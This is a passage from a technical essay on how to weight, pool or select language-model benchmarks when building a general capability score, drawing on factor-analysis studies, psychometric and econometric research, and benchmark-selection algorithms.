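The best possible weights instead favour the two non-maths benchmarks. The general part depends only on 4u + 2v, so we hold that sum fixed and minimise the unwanted variance, 6.36u² + 1.02v². This gives u = 0.32v and a squared correlation of 0.76. Keeping just one maths benchmark and the two others, with equal weights, gives 0.74. The maths factor then appears in only one of the three scores, where it acts like any other remainder.

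| Method | Share of variance from G | From the maths factor | From remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 of all six | 67.7% | 27.1% | 5.2% |
| Equal weights, all six | 70.5% | 23.0% | 6.5% |
| One maths test and the two others | 74.2% | 6.1% | 19.7% |
| Optimal weights, all six | 75.9% | 8.5% | 15.6% |

PC1 contains the least variance from remainders but is still the worst measure of G in the table, because it maximises variance, including the variance the maths benchmarks share beyond G. Suppose model X is half a standard deviation ahead of model Y in G, and Y is a full standard deviation ahead of X in the maths factor. Ignoring remainders, the equal-weighted sum of all six benchmarks puts Y ahead, because Y gains 2.4 points from the maths factor and X gains 2.1 from G. On the three selected benchmarks, X leads by 1.05 to 0.6.

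PC1 tilts towards the subject with the most benchmarks in the pool. With ten maths benchmarks instead of four, its squared correlation with G falls further, to 0.62, and that of an equal-weighted average falls to 0.65. With ten coding benchmarks and one maths benchmark, the same calculation would favour models that are good at coding. The number of benchmarks on a subject partly reflects how easy it is to write and grade questions on it, so this tilt may not match what users care about.

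An ordinary single-factor model makes the problem worse. Because the four maths benchmarks agree closely, the fit assigns them small remainders and therefore large weights, about eight times those of the other two. The resulting score has a squared correlation with G of only 0.58. The model needs a separate maths factor to avoid this. The ECI may be vulnerable to a similar error, since it gives more weight to benchmarks that fit its common scale closely, and a large cluster of similar benchmarks can shift that scale towards what they measure.

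The reliability formula wouldn't reveal the problem either. The average correlation among the six benchmarks is 0.63, which gives a reliability of 0.91 if we assume that all the agreement comes from G. The true reliability with equal weights is 0.71. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from a shared reliance on mathematics rather than from G.

### How much a selection has to get right

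If there were no maths factor and each of the six benchmarks still loaded 0.7 on G, pooling all six would give 0.85, compared with 0.74 for any three. With equal weights, pooling and selecting do equally well when the maths benchmarks load about 0.5 on the maths factor. They then correlate at about 0.75 with one another and at 0.49 with the rest. An analyst can check the correlation matrix for such a gap before deciding whether to drop any benchmarks.

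Selection also works only if the analyst picks well. Of the 20 ways to choose three benchmarks from the six, only the four that combine one maths benchmark with both of the others beat the full pool. Twelve contain two maths benchmarks and score 0.66, and four contain only maths benchmarks and score 0.54. A random choice of three therefore has an 80% chance of doing worse than the full pool.

Combining the two approaches does almost as well as using the optimal weights. If the analyst averages the four maths benchmarks into one score, then averages that score with the other two, the squared correlation with G is also 0.76. This method requires sorting the benchmarks into the correct groups but not estimating any loadings, and it keeps the benefit of running four maths tests. The fixed category weights in Artificial Analysis' index limit the influence of over-represented subjects in the same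 way, provided its categories match the abilities that the benchmarks share.

### Equal weights and optimal weights

Psychologists studied the choice of weights long before anyone tested language models. They usually had an outcome to predict, such as students' grades, and compared regression weights with a plain sum of the standardised predictors. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights predict almost as well as regression weights. His theorem assumes k uncorrelated predictors, all pointing in the right direction, whose true regression coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to Wainer, replacing every coefficient with 0.5 then lowers the explained variance by less than k/96 on average.

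Wainer's proof contains an arithmetic error. The loss for each predictor is the squared distance between its coefficient and 0.5, and the average squared distance from the middle of an interval 0.5 wide is 0.5² ÷ 12, or 1/48. The expected loss for k predictors is therefore k/48, twice Wainer's figure. The assumptions also limit the number of predictors to about three, because uncorrelated predictors with such coefficients explain 27% of the variance each on average. Three would explain 81% of the variance with the right weights, and equal weights would lose about 6 percentage points of that, which is still a modest loss when the right weights are unknown.

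According to Wainer, the statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated variables, nearly any set of positive weights gives nearly the same predictions. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from this that weights usually have little effect on how candidates rank. Even with only two tests, X and Y, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 if the tests are uncorrelated and at 0.96 if the tests correlate at 0.7.

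The six-test example shows the limit of this result. PC1 and the equal-weighted average correlate at 0.998 there, so the choice between them makes almost no difference, but both give too much weight to maths. Agreement between two pooled indices built from the same benchmarks is therefore little evidence that either measures general capability.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared how well equal weights and regression weights predicted real outcomes. A fair comparison tests the regression weights on cases that were not used to fit them, since weights look better on the data that produced them.

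| Outcome to predict | Cases and predictors | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The figures are correlations with the outcome. Regression did clearly better in the largest sample and worse in both small ones. According to Dawes, equal weights tend to do better when there are fewer than 15 to 20 cases per predictor. Here each language model is a case, so by that rule a regression on 40 benchmarks would need 600 to 800 models, and Epoch AI's list has 264. Models from the same family also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. The rule doesn't apply to PC1, which isn't fitted to an outcome, but its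 weights still come from correlations that may be unstable in a small sample.

Equal weights did well in these studies partly because someone had already chosen sensible predictors. Dawes stresses that experts are good at knowing which variables to look at but poor at combining them. The evidence therefore supports selecting benchmarks carefully and then weighting them equally, rather than adding up every benchmark available.

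A formula in the same article also shows how far pooling can help with an outside outcome. If M tests each correlate at c with the outcome and at r with one another, their average correlates with it at

c√M ÷ √(1 + (M − 1)r)

With c = 0.5 and r = 0.7, this is 0.50 for one test, 0.56 for three and 0.59 for ten. It stays below 0.60 however many tests of the same kind the analyst adds. Only a test that captures some other part of the outcome can raise that limit.

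### When more data make a factor worse

Economists encountered the over-representation problem when they began extracting factors from more than a hundred economic series to forecast output and inflation. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, start with an analyst who accidentally includes every series twice. The pool doubles, but the error of the estimated factor stays the same because each copy repeats its original's error.

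Adding new series can even do harm if they are noisy. Let N₁ series have error variance s₁², and let N₂ further series have a larger error variance, s₂². The plain average of all of them is less precise than the average of the first N₁ alone if

(N₁s₁² + N₂s₂²) ÷ (N₁ + N₂)² > s₁² ÷ N₁

Doubling the size of the pool makes an equally weighted average less accurate when the new series have more than three times the error variance of the old ones. Weights that reflect each series' noise would avoid this loss, but the analyst would have to estimate them.

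Boivin and Ng also simulated a pool with two unrelated factors and forecast an outcome that depended only on the weaker one. With 20 series for each factor, PC1 of all 40 tracked the stronger factor, and the forecast was useless, with a relative error of 1.07. The error was 0.28 with only the 20 relevant series and 0.30 with two components from all 40. The full pool therefore contained the necessary information, but compressing it into one number lost it. Adding a second component doesn't solve this problem for anyone who needs a single number.

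On real data, the case for a smaller pool is weaker. The researchers used 147 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998 to forecast eight indicators 12 months ahead. For 115 of the series, the part not explained by the factors had a correlation above 0.5 with the unexplained part of another series. To reduce this overlap, they dropped the series whose unexplained parts most resembled those of others, leaving 33. The table shows squared forecast errors relative to those of a simple forecast based on each indicator's own past, so lower is better.

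| Series used | Real activity (four indicators) | Prices (four indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| All 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 33, chosen using the whole period | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 33, chosen using only data available at the time | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| All 147, with less weight on overlapping series | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 46 on prices, interest rates, money and exchange rates | 0.63 | 1.05 |

The apparent win for selection in the second row relied on choosing series with later data that a forecaster would not have had. Without that data, the 33 series roughly tied with the full set on real activity and did worse on prices. The selection rule was also sensitive to how many common factors it removed first. When the researchers removed three instead of six, the error of the 33 series on real activity rose to 0.94. Giving overlapping series less weight worked as well as the best version of dropping them and kept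 all the data.

Whether a selection helps can depend on what is being forecast. The last row has both the best and the worst result in the table. The 46 series forecast real activity better than the full set did, but they did worse than the simple forecast on prices. Boivin and Ng attribute the result on real activity to the large number of real-activity series in the full set, which dominated its main factor.

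Bai and Ng (2008), in *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors*, chose the series separately for each outcome before extracting any factors. In the 2006 working version, they forecast US inflation between 1970 and 2003 from 132 series. Their most successful selection method ranks the series one at a time, given those already picked, so a near-copy of an earlier pick ranks low. They then computed principal components from the top 30. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the relative error was 0.57, compared with 0.60 for components from all 132 series. The advantage disappeared under one of the three tuning settings they tried.

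The selection method mattered as much as whether to select at all. Testing each series separately and keeping all those with a statistically significant link to inflation raised the error to 0.65, which was worse than using every series. Many series that carry the same information can pass such a test. Using the five top-ranked series directly, without components, gave an error of 0.59, nearly as low as the best pool's. Components from 30 selected series predicted industrial production, employment and personal income better than components from all 132, but not retail sales, for which using the top few series directly worked best.

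The chosen series changed with the forecast horizon too. Interest rates dominated the list for inflation one month ahead, while the money supply, housing starts and employment were more useful a year ahead. Selecting series this way requires an outcome that the analyst can measure many times, and Bai and Ng had at least ten years of monthly data for every forecast. Nobody observes general capability directly, so it has no such record. Their method suits an analyst who wants to predict a specific result, such as how often a model completes software tasks, and already has that result for many models.

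### Why a precise selection goes out of date

The calculations so far assume that a benchmark is equally informative about every model. Under the ECI, as the ARC-AGI example showed, a score near 50% locates a model much more precisely than one near 100%. For a benchmark with noise level σ and slope α, and a model with an expected score of μ, the approximate error of a capability estimate from that one score is the noise, 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), divided by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ):

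error ≈ 2σ ÷ (α × √(μ(1 − μ)))

A steep slope makes the error small when μ is near one half, but it also pushes μ towards 1 quickly as models improve, which makes the error grow. The next table compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, using Epoch AI's slopes for ARC-AGI (0.21) and WeirdML (0.08). It assumes a noise level of 0.1 for both, a round number for illustration, not Epoch AI's estimate.

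| Model's capability above the benchmark's difficulty | Steep: expected score | Steep: error in ECI points | Shallow: expected score | Shallow: error in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 1.9 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 10 points | 89% | 3.1 | 69% | 5.4 |
| 18 points | 98% | 6.4 | 81% | 6.4 |
| 25 points | 99.5% | 13 | 88% | 7.7 |

For a model whose capability equals the benchmarks' difficulty, it would take about seven shallow benchmarks to match one steep one. For a model 18 points above that difficulty, one shallow benchmark is as good as one steep one, and at 25 points above, the shallow one is clearly better. GPT-5 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scores 20 points higher on the ECI scale. Someone who picked the steep benchmark because it best separated the leading models would therefore have to replace it after about a year. Epoch AI also treats a steep curve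 as a sign that a benchmark will saturate quickly.

The formula is an approximation and is least accurate for scores near 100%. A score of 99.5% puts a lower limit on a model's capability but hardly any upper limit, so the real uncertainty is lopsided.

Pooling can protect against this if the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Consider two sets of three steep benchmarks with independent errors and known difficulties. In one set, all three have a difficulty of 145. In the other, the difficulties are 130, 145 and 160. For a model at 145, the identical set has an error of 1.1 points and the spread-out set has an error of 1.7. For a model at 170, the errors are 7.6 and 3.0. The spread-out set is therefore less precise at first but stays useful for longer as models improve. Epoch AI similarly says it added older benchmarks to the ECI because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more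 precise.

However, a wide range of difficulties does not correct for group factors. Three maths benchmarks of rising difficulty could track models for years, but they would favour models that are unusually good at maths throughout. To guard against both problems, a pool needs easy and hard benchmarks in each of several subjects.

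## What correlation studies show about a single dimension

A single capability score is a good summary only if one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. Researchers studying the correlations between benchmarks have found anywhere from no common dimension to eight. Their studies covered different models and tests, and also used different rules for deciding which dimensions to count.

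### How to count dimensions

With enough models, a principal component analysis of p benchmarks produces p components, so the analyst must decide how many to keep. Each component has an eigenvalue, the λ from the calculation of PC1, and the eigenvalues add up to p. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single standardised benchmark.

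Kaiser's rule is too lenient in small samples because chance correlations between unrelated benchmarks push some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst fills many tables the size of the real one with random numbers, or shuffles each real column separately, and computes the eigenvalues each time. The largest real eigenvalue must exceed the largest random one, the second largest must exceed the second-largest random one, and so on until one fails. A common version requires each real eigenvalue to exceed 95% of its random counterparts.

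In a large random table with n models, the biggest eigenvalue is about

(1 + √(p ÷ n))²

For 19 benchmarks and 4,395 models, the largest eigenvalue expected from uncorrelated data is 1.14, so parallel analysis sets almost the same threshold as Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. For 44 benchmarks and 60 models, the largest expected eigenvalue is 3.4, and more than a dozen components of uncorrelated data would pass Kaiser's rule.

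Wang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on five scores for 18 models. Three scores came from tests of how safely AI agents behave, and the other two came from the knowledge exams MMLU and GPQA. PC1 explained 48.7% of the variance, an eigenvalue of 2.44, which is above the parallel analysis threshold of 2.18. In shuffled versions of the table, the first eigenvalue had a median of 1.71, so PC1 would typically explain about a third of the variance even if the five scores were unrelated. When the researchers used ranks instead of raw scores, PC1's share fell to 40.8%, an eigenvalue of 2.04, and parallel analysis kept no component.

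The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22. Noise doesn't explain this, because when the researchers split each safety benchmark's questions into random halves, the halves agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of at least 0.96. The benchmarks were measuring different things. PC1 gave AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks, the opposite sign from the other four scores. If an analyst had used PC1 as a safety score, with higher results on the other tests counting as safer, models would have lost points for refusing harmful tasks. AgentHarm's sign also depended on the sample, reversing when the researchers left out Meta's models. They concluded that the data don't support a common safety factor.

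### Three factors, one factor or eight

Studies of capability benchmarks find much stronger correlations. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of language-model tests. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which stops adding factors when the improvement in fit no longer justifies the added complexity, gave three factors, as did a Bayesian analysis. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the three explained 82% of the variance, and none explained more than 33%.

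These results are fragile. The three-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.70, below the 0.90 that social scientists usually require. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on OpenAI's two largest InstructGPT models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. The two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores, so the factor may reflect how OpenAI trained them as much as a general division between abilities.

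Results from a much larger sample suggest one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, later updated with scores from March 2024) used Open LLM Leaderboard results for 591 models, which remained after near-duplicates were removed from an initial 3,862. All correlations between the 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of human intelligence.

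The choice of tests probably made the general factor look stronger. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, and the three that covered specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor's share.

Their parallel analysis indicated a single dimension, but a model with only one factor fitted the correlations poorly. Adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and direct links between three pairs of similar tests, produced an acceptable fit. PC1 alone would not have shown this extra structure. With 12 tests and a mean correlation of 0.73, PC1 explains at least 75% of the variance, about ten percentage points more than the general factor.

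*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest count, eight factors, from running 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include graduate-level reasoning, comprehension of long documents, and social and ethical judgement. The researchers chose the number by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Both criteria are loose for a table of this size, and noise in the tests can increase the number of factors needed to reach 85%. The researchers don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

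Eight factors can also be consistent with one dominant dimension. Maimon and colleagues keep their factors uncorrelated and favour rotating them so that each task loads strongly on only a few. This rotation leaves the total explained variance unchanged but spreads any general factor's variance across the factors. The rotated factors are useful for describing what a particular model is good at. In one of their examples, two models had nearly the same Chatbot Arena rating (1322 and 1316) but clearly different skill profiles.

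Comparing rival structures directly avoids some of these problems. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted six structures to answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It also measured how often each structure gave a correct held-out answer a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. The rate was 90% with a single general factor and 95% when a separate factor for each benchmark was added. Six unrelated benchmark factors without a general one also reached 95%, but that structure fitted the correlations worst. A general factor thus helps explain why benchmarks agree, but doesn't fully capture how models perform on each one.

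### Epoch AI's newer benchmarks

Most of the tests in these studies are now too easy for leading models, but Epoch AI's data cover harder ones. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs is 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

This gap is small enough to favour pooling. Selecting three tests was better than pooling all six in the six-test example, where the correlations were 0.85 and 0.49. If the correlations are 0.79 and 0.68 instead, the full pool has a squared correlation with the general factor of 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the three selected tests.

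However, some of Epoch AI's correlations rest on very few models. The minimum is five per pair of benchmarks, and with five models the rank correlation between two unrelated tests has a standard deviation of 0.5. Individual benchmarks can also differ from the overall pattern. Their correlations with the ECI have a median of 0.90 but go as low as 0.46, even though the index includes all of these benchmarks.

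Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in the data behind the ECI, using models released up to late 2025. The first principal component explained about half the variance. The dozen benchmarks that made up 80% of its total weight all had positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

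Half is less than 65.6% and almost the same as the figure for the agent-safety scores. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the share of variance that PC1 explains by chance falls as the number of benchmarks grows. With 30 benchmarks and 60 models, for example, PC1 would explain only about 9% of the variance in unrelated scores. In the parallel analysis, PC1 was far above the random level, another component was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise.

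The borderline component had positive weights for tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights for tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. A pooled score based on PC1 leaves out this difference, so two models could have the same score even though one is better at office tasks and the other at mathematics.

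The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores could have affected both components. Epoch AI included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, then replaced each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so in the invented table from the start, this method could never give D a Reading score above C's 97, although D is the strongest model. Pulling extreme models towards the middle weakens correlations. But the most similar models tend to have similar general capability, so copying their results can strengthen PC1.

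The risk is greater for the Claude component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the filled-in computer-use scores for the whole family can be based on a few real results. The analysis would then treat the same evidence as several independent observations. To check for this, an analyst could delete the cells missing from the real table from each random table, then fill them in the same way before computing its eigenvalues. Epoch AI says only that its random tables have the same shape as the real one. The Claude pattern may well be real, but the parallel analysis doesn't rule out that the filled-in scores exaggerated it.

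### Model size and release date

Models released years apart differ on almost everything. Newer models usually have more training data, more computing power and better training methods, so their scores rise together on tests that may otherwise have little in common. If release date correlates with benchmark X at a and with benchmark Y at b, then the correlation between the two benchmarks is

a × b + c × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

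where c is the correlation that remains once the date trend has been removed from both. The first term comes entirely from the shared trend.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of this effect. The date trend accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. These shares are a² and b², so the trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.58. With the trend removed, the correlation was 0.47. The formula then gives a total correlation of 0.76, most of it due to the models' release dates.

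Even so, Krakauer found a strong common dimension after removing the date trend. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, PC1 explained 77% of the variance, down from 90% before the removal, and parallel analysis still kept exactly one component. Models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark therefore tended to be unusually good on the others too.

Krakauer also argues that the common dimension has weakened since developers began training models specifically for reasoning. On four benchmarks, PC1's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, and with so few, PC1 would explain around 60% of the variance by chance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The decline is therefore weak evidence that capabilities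 are becoming more specialised.

Epoch AI's correlations also depend on the range of model dates. Its data for METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks the length of tasks models can complete, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to a Claude model from 2025. Almost any other test would rank those two models in the same order, but rankings can differ more among models from a single year. Halving the spread of general capability, as in the earlier reliability calculation, would lower the squared correlation from 0.88 to 0.65 for the full pool of six tests and from 0.86 to 0.61 for the selected three, so pooling would keep its advantage.

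Model size also accounts for part of the correlation between tasks. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles and language tasks. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters (the values learned in training), and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. A substantial common dimension therefore remains among models of the same size.

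The thesis's own comparisons weaken Kearns's stronger argument, that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. On raw scores, the largest factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured capabilities model, which includes size and applies a logit transformation, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But a model with the transformation and without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The transformation, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

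Whether to adjust for model size or date depends on the question. If larger models are more capable, adjusting for size also removes some of the capability the score is meant to measure. A trend over several years should include the capability differences that come with size. The adjusted correlations are more relevant to a choice between two models of similar size and age, because those models lack the difference in scale that makes benchmark scores correlate.

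The sample and the counting rule together explain much of the disagreement between the studies:

| Study | Models and tests | Rule | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method and Bayesian analysis | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then model fit | One, plus a smaller factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight |
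| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, benchmarks from 2023 on | Parallel analysis | One, plus a borderline component |
| Krakauer | 19 models, five benchmarks | Parallel analysis after removing the date trend | One |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | Five, or six after removing size |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 models, three safety tests and two exams | Parallel analysis on ranks | None |

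Kearns finds more dimensions than the other studies that used parallel analysis, partly because its sample is larger. With thousands of models, random eigenvalues barely exceed 1, so parallel analysis retains even a minor group factor. Many leaderboard entries are also slightly altered copies of the same few models. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating them as independent exaggerates precision and lets the most copied model families shape the results. For pooling scores, the size of the first dimension relative to the others matters more than the number of dimensions.

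### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each requires its own work. Scores still rise together because developers work on all the abilities at once to meet customers' demand for models that can do everything.

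Both worlds can produce the same correlation matrix, and so can a third arrangement that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed for human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on a random 70 of them. Two tests have 49 skills in common on average. If all the skills matter equally, the tests correlate at 49 ÷ 70, or 0.70, close to the median in Epoch AI's data. PC1 would explain a large share of the variance, even though no single ability causes the correlations.

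The difference between the contingent and deep worlds becomes important when developers change their priorities. Suppose an index averages three coding tests and one maths test, and a developer's models gain 10 points a year on all four, so the index also rises by 10 points a year. The developer then moves its maths team to coding, and the next model gains 20 points on each coding test and none in maths. The index rises by 15 points, which looks like an acceleration, but anyone who uses the model for maths sees no progress. This can happen in the contingent world, where the two subjects need separate work. In the deep world, better coding would come from better general ability, so maths scores would rise too.

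A pooled score is therefore more robust in the deep world, where almost any sensible set of tests would track the same ability and a higher score would also predict better results on untested tasks. In the contingent world, the score summarises how much work developers have put into the tested skills. Weights derived from past correlations can also become outdated, because those correlations partly reflect how developers used to divide their effort.

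The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight support for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agent tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests they don't expect general improvement to be enough, although such training could carry over to other tasks.

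Burnell and colleagues found an earlier sign that training choices can raise one ability without raising another. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). The reasoning correlation is uncertain because the study covered only 29 models and the two InstructGPT models scored far above the rest on reasoning.

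A better test would use a task that developers have not trained their models for. If scores on it closely followed general capability, that would support the deep view. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, so the well-known exceptions may not be typical.

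## Predicting the rest from a few chosen benchmarks

If one dimension accounts for most of the correlation between benchmarks, a model's scores on a few of them should be enough to predict its scores on many others. An evaluator could then run five benchmarks on a new model instead of fifty. Two papers from 2026 tested how well this works. Alex Smola's *Submodular Benchmark Selection* compares rules for choosing the benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, a method for filling in the missing cells of a sparse score matrix, and used it to search for the most informative small set of benchmarks.

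### Selection as an algorithm

Smola's procedure uses models that already have scores to estimate each benchmark's mean and standard deviation, and the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. A new model is then tested on only the selected benchmarks, and a linear regression predicts its other scores.

With one selected benchmark, the prediction is the model's z-score on that benchmark multiplied by the correlation. In the invented table from the start, Maths and Science correlate at 0.90 and D's z-score in Maths is 1.34, so its predicted z-score in Science is 1.21. That corresponds to 69.5%, while D actually scored 75%. With several selected benchmarks, the prediction for an unselected benchmark j is

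predicted z_j = R_jA × R_AA⁻¹ × z_A

Here z_A holds the model's z-scores on the selected set A, R_jA holds the correlations of those benchmarks with j, and R_AA holds their correlations with one another. The inverse of R_AA keeps the regression from counting the same information twice. If two selected benchmarks each correlate with the target at 0.7, either one alone explains 49% of the target's variance. Together they explain 65% if they correlate with each other at 0.5, but only 52% if they correlate at 0.9.

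To measure accuracy, Smola predicts the unselected scores of models that played no part in the fit, and calculates

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared z-scores)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Guessing the earlier models' average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

The remaining problem is which benchmarks to select. The knowledge exam MMLU has 57 subjects, so there are about 4.2 million possible sets of five. A greedy algorithm avoids checking them all by picking the best subject first, then repeatedly adding the one that contributes most to those already chosen. Selecting five subjects this way takes only 275 comparisons.

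### What makes a selection good

Smola compares four definitions of the "best" set of benchmarks. One of them, explained variance, takes the share of each benchmark's variance that a regression on the selected set explains, and sums it over all benchmarks. If the estimated correlations were exact, the set with the largest sum would also have the highest R² on new models.

Facility location is named after the problem of placing a few facilities so that every customer is close to one. It scores each benchmark by its correlation with the most similar selected benchmark, its proxy, and counts negative correlations as zero. This ignores what several proxies could explain together, but it avoids inverting a matrix of uncertain correlations. For this objective, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. On the four main datasets, it reached at least 96% when choosing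 three benchmarks.

Entropy and mutual information come from research on sensor placement. Entropy measures how unpredictable the selected scores are as a group, so the greedy algorithm keeps adding the benchmark that the current selection predicts worst. Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reduce uncertainty about the others. It uses a logarithmic scale, so cutting a benchmark's unexplained variance from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.5, although the larger cut removes 50 times as much squared error.

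Smola also tests three simpler rules. The first takes the benchmarks with the highest average correlation with all the others, even if they duplicate one another. The second looks for the benchmarks that best span the leading principal components, using the first five components to choose five benchmarks, for example. The third picks benchmarks at random.

An example from the paper shows how the rules differ. It has three near-duplicate chemistry tests, two other tests that correlate weakly with them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Suppose the chemistry tests correlate with one another at 0.95 and with the two other tests at 0.2, and the two other tests correlate with each other at 0.3. The average then correlates at about 0.80 with each of those two tests and at about 0.25 with each chemistry test.

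Under facility location, a chemistry test scores 3.55: 1 for covering itself, 1.9 for covering the other two chemistry tests, and 0.65 for covering the rest. The average scores 3.35 and the outlier scores 1. Once the set includes a chemistry test, adding another would add only 0.05, while the average would add 1.95 and the outlier 1.

| Rule | First pick | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location or explained variance | A chemistry test | The average |
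| Entropy | A chemistry test | The outlier |
| Mutual information | The average | Two chemistry tests |
| Highest average correlation | A chemistry test | The other two chemistry tests |
| Principal components, two picks | The average | A chemistry test |

The entropy rule favors the outlier because no other test predicts it, but the outlier doesn't help predict the other tests. The mutual information rule picks the average first because the other tests predict it almost perfectly, and it later picks a redundant second chemistry test. The principal-component rule does as well here as facility location because the chemistry tests and the other group each produce one large component.

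### Eleven datasets

Smola ran the comparison on eleven score matrices built from public results. For each matrix, Smola randomly divided the models into ten groups five times and held out each group in turn, which gave 50 splits. Every rule was tested on the same splits, so none had an easier set of models to predict. The table shows the average R² for five of the matrices when five benchmarks are selected. MTEB is a collection of tasks for models that convert text into lists of numbers, and the merged matrix combines nine leaderboards.

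| Rule | MMLU (5,452 models, complete) | MTEB (263 models, 77% filled) | Merged (118 models, 31% filled) | Epoch AI's data | BenchPress (83 models, 34% filled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.919 | 0.767 | 0.614 | 0.475 | 0.053 |
| Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.593 | 0.458 | −0.085 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 0.755 | 0.483 | 0.303 | 0.060 |
| Entropy | 0.913 | 0.746 | 0.503 | 0.426 | −0.300 |
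| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.767 | 0.465 | 0.183 | −0.059 |
| Highest average correlation | 0.875 | 0.687 | 0.481 | 0.416 | 0.032 |
| Random | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.563 | 0.306 | 0.120 |

On MMLU, the choice of rule matters little. An R² of 0.919 corresponds to a typical error of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 for subjects picked by principal components and 0.33 for subjects picked at random. Two components explain 90% of the variance in MMLU, and almost any five subjects capture both. The exception is the rule that picks the subjects with the highest average correlation. Its five subjects correlate with one another at 0.98 on average, so they are nearly redundant and predict the other subjects less accurately than random picks do.

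Careful selection helps more when fewer benchmarks are chosen. With a single MMLU subject, the best selection rules reach 0.860 and random choice reaches 0.751. On MTEB, facility location leads random choice by 0.157 with one task, but by only 0.023 with five, which is within the margin of error.

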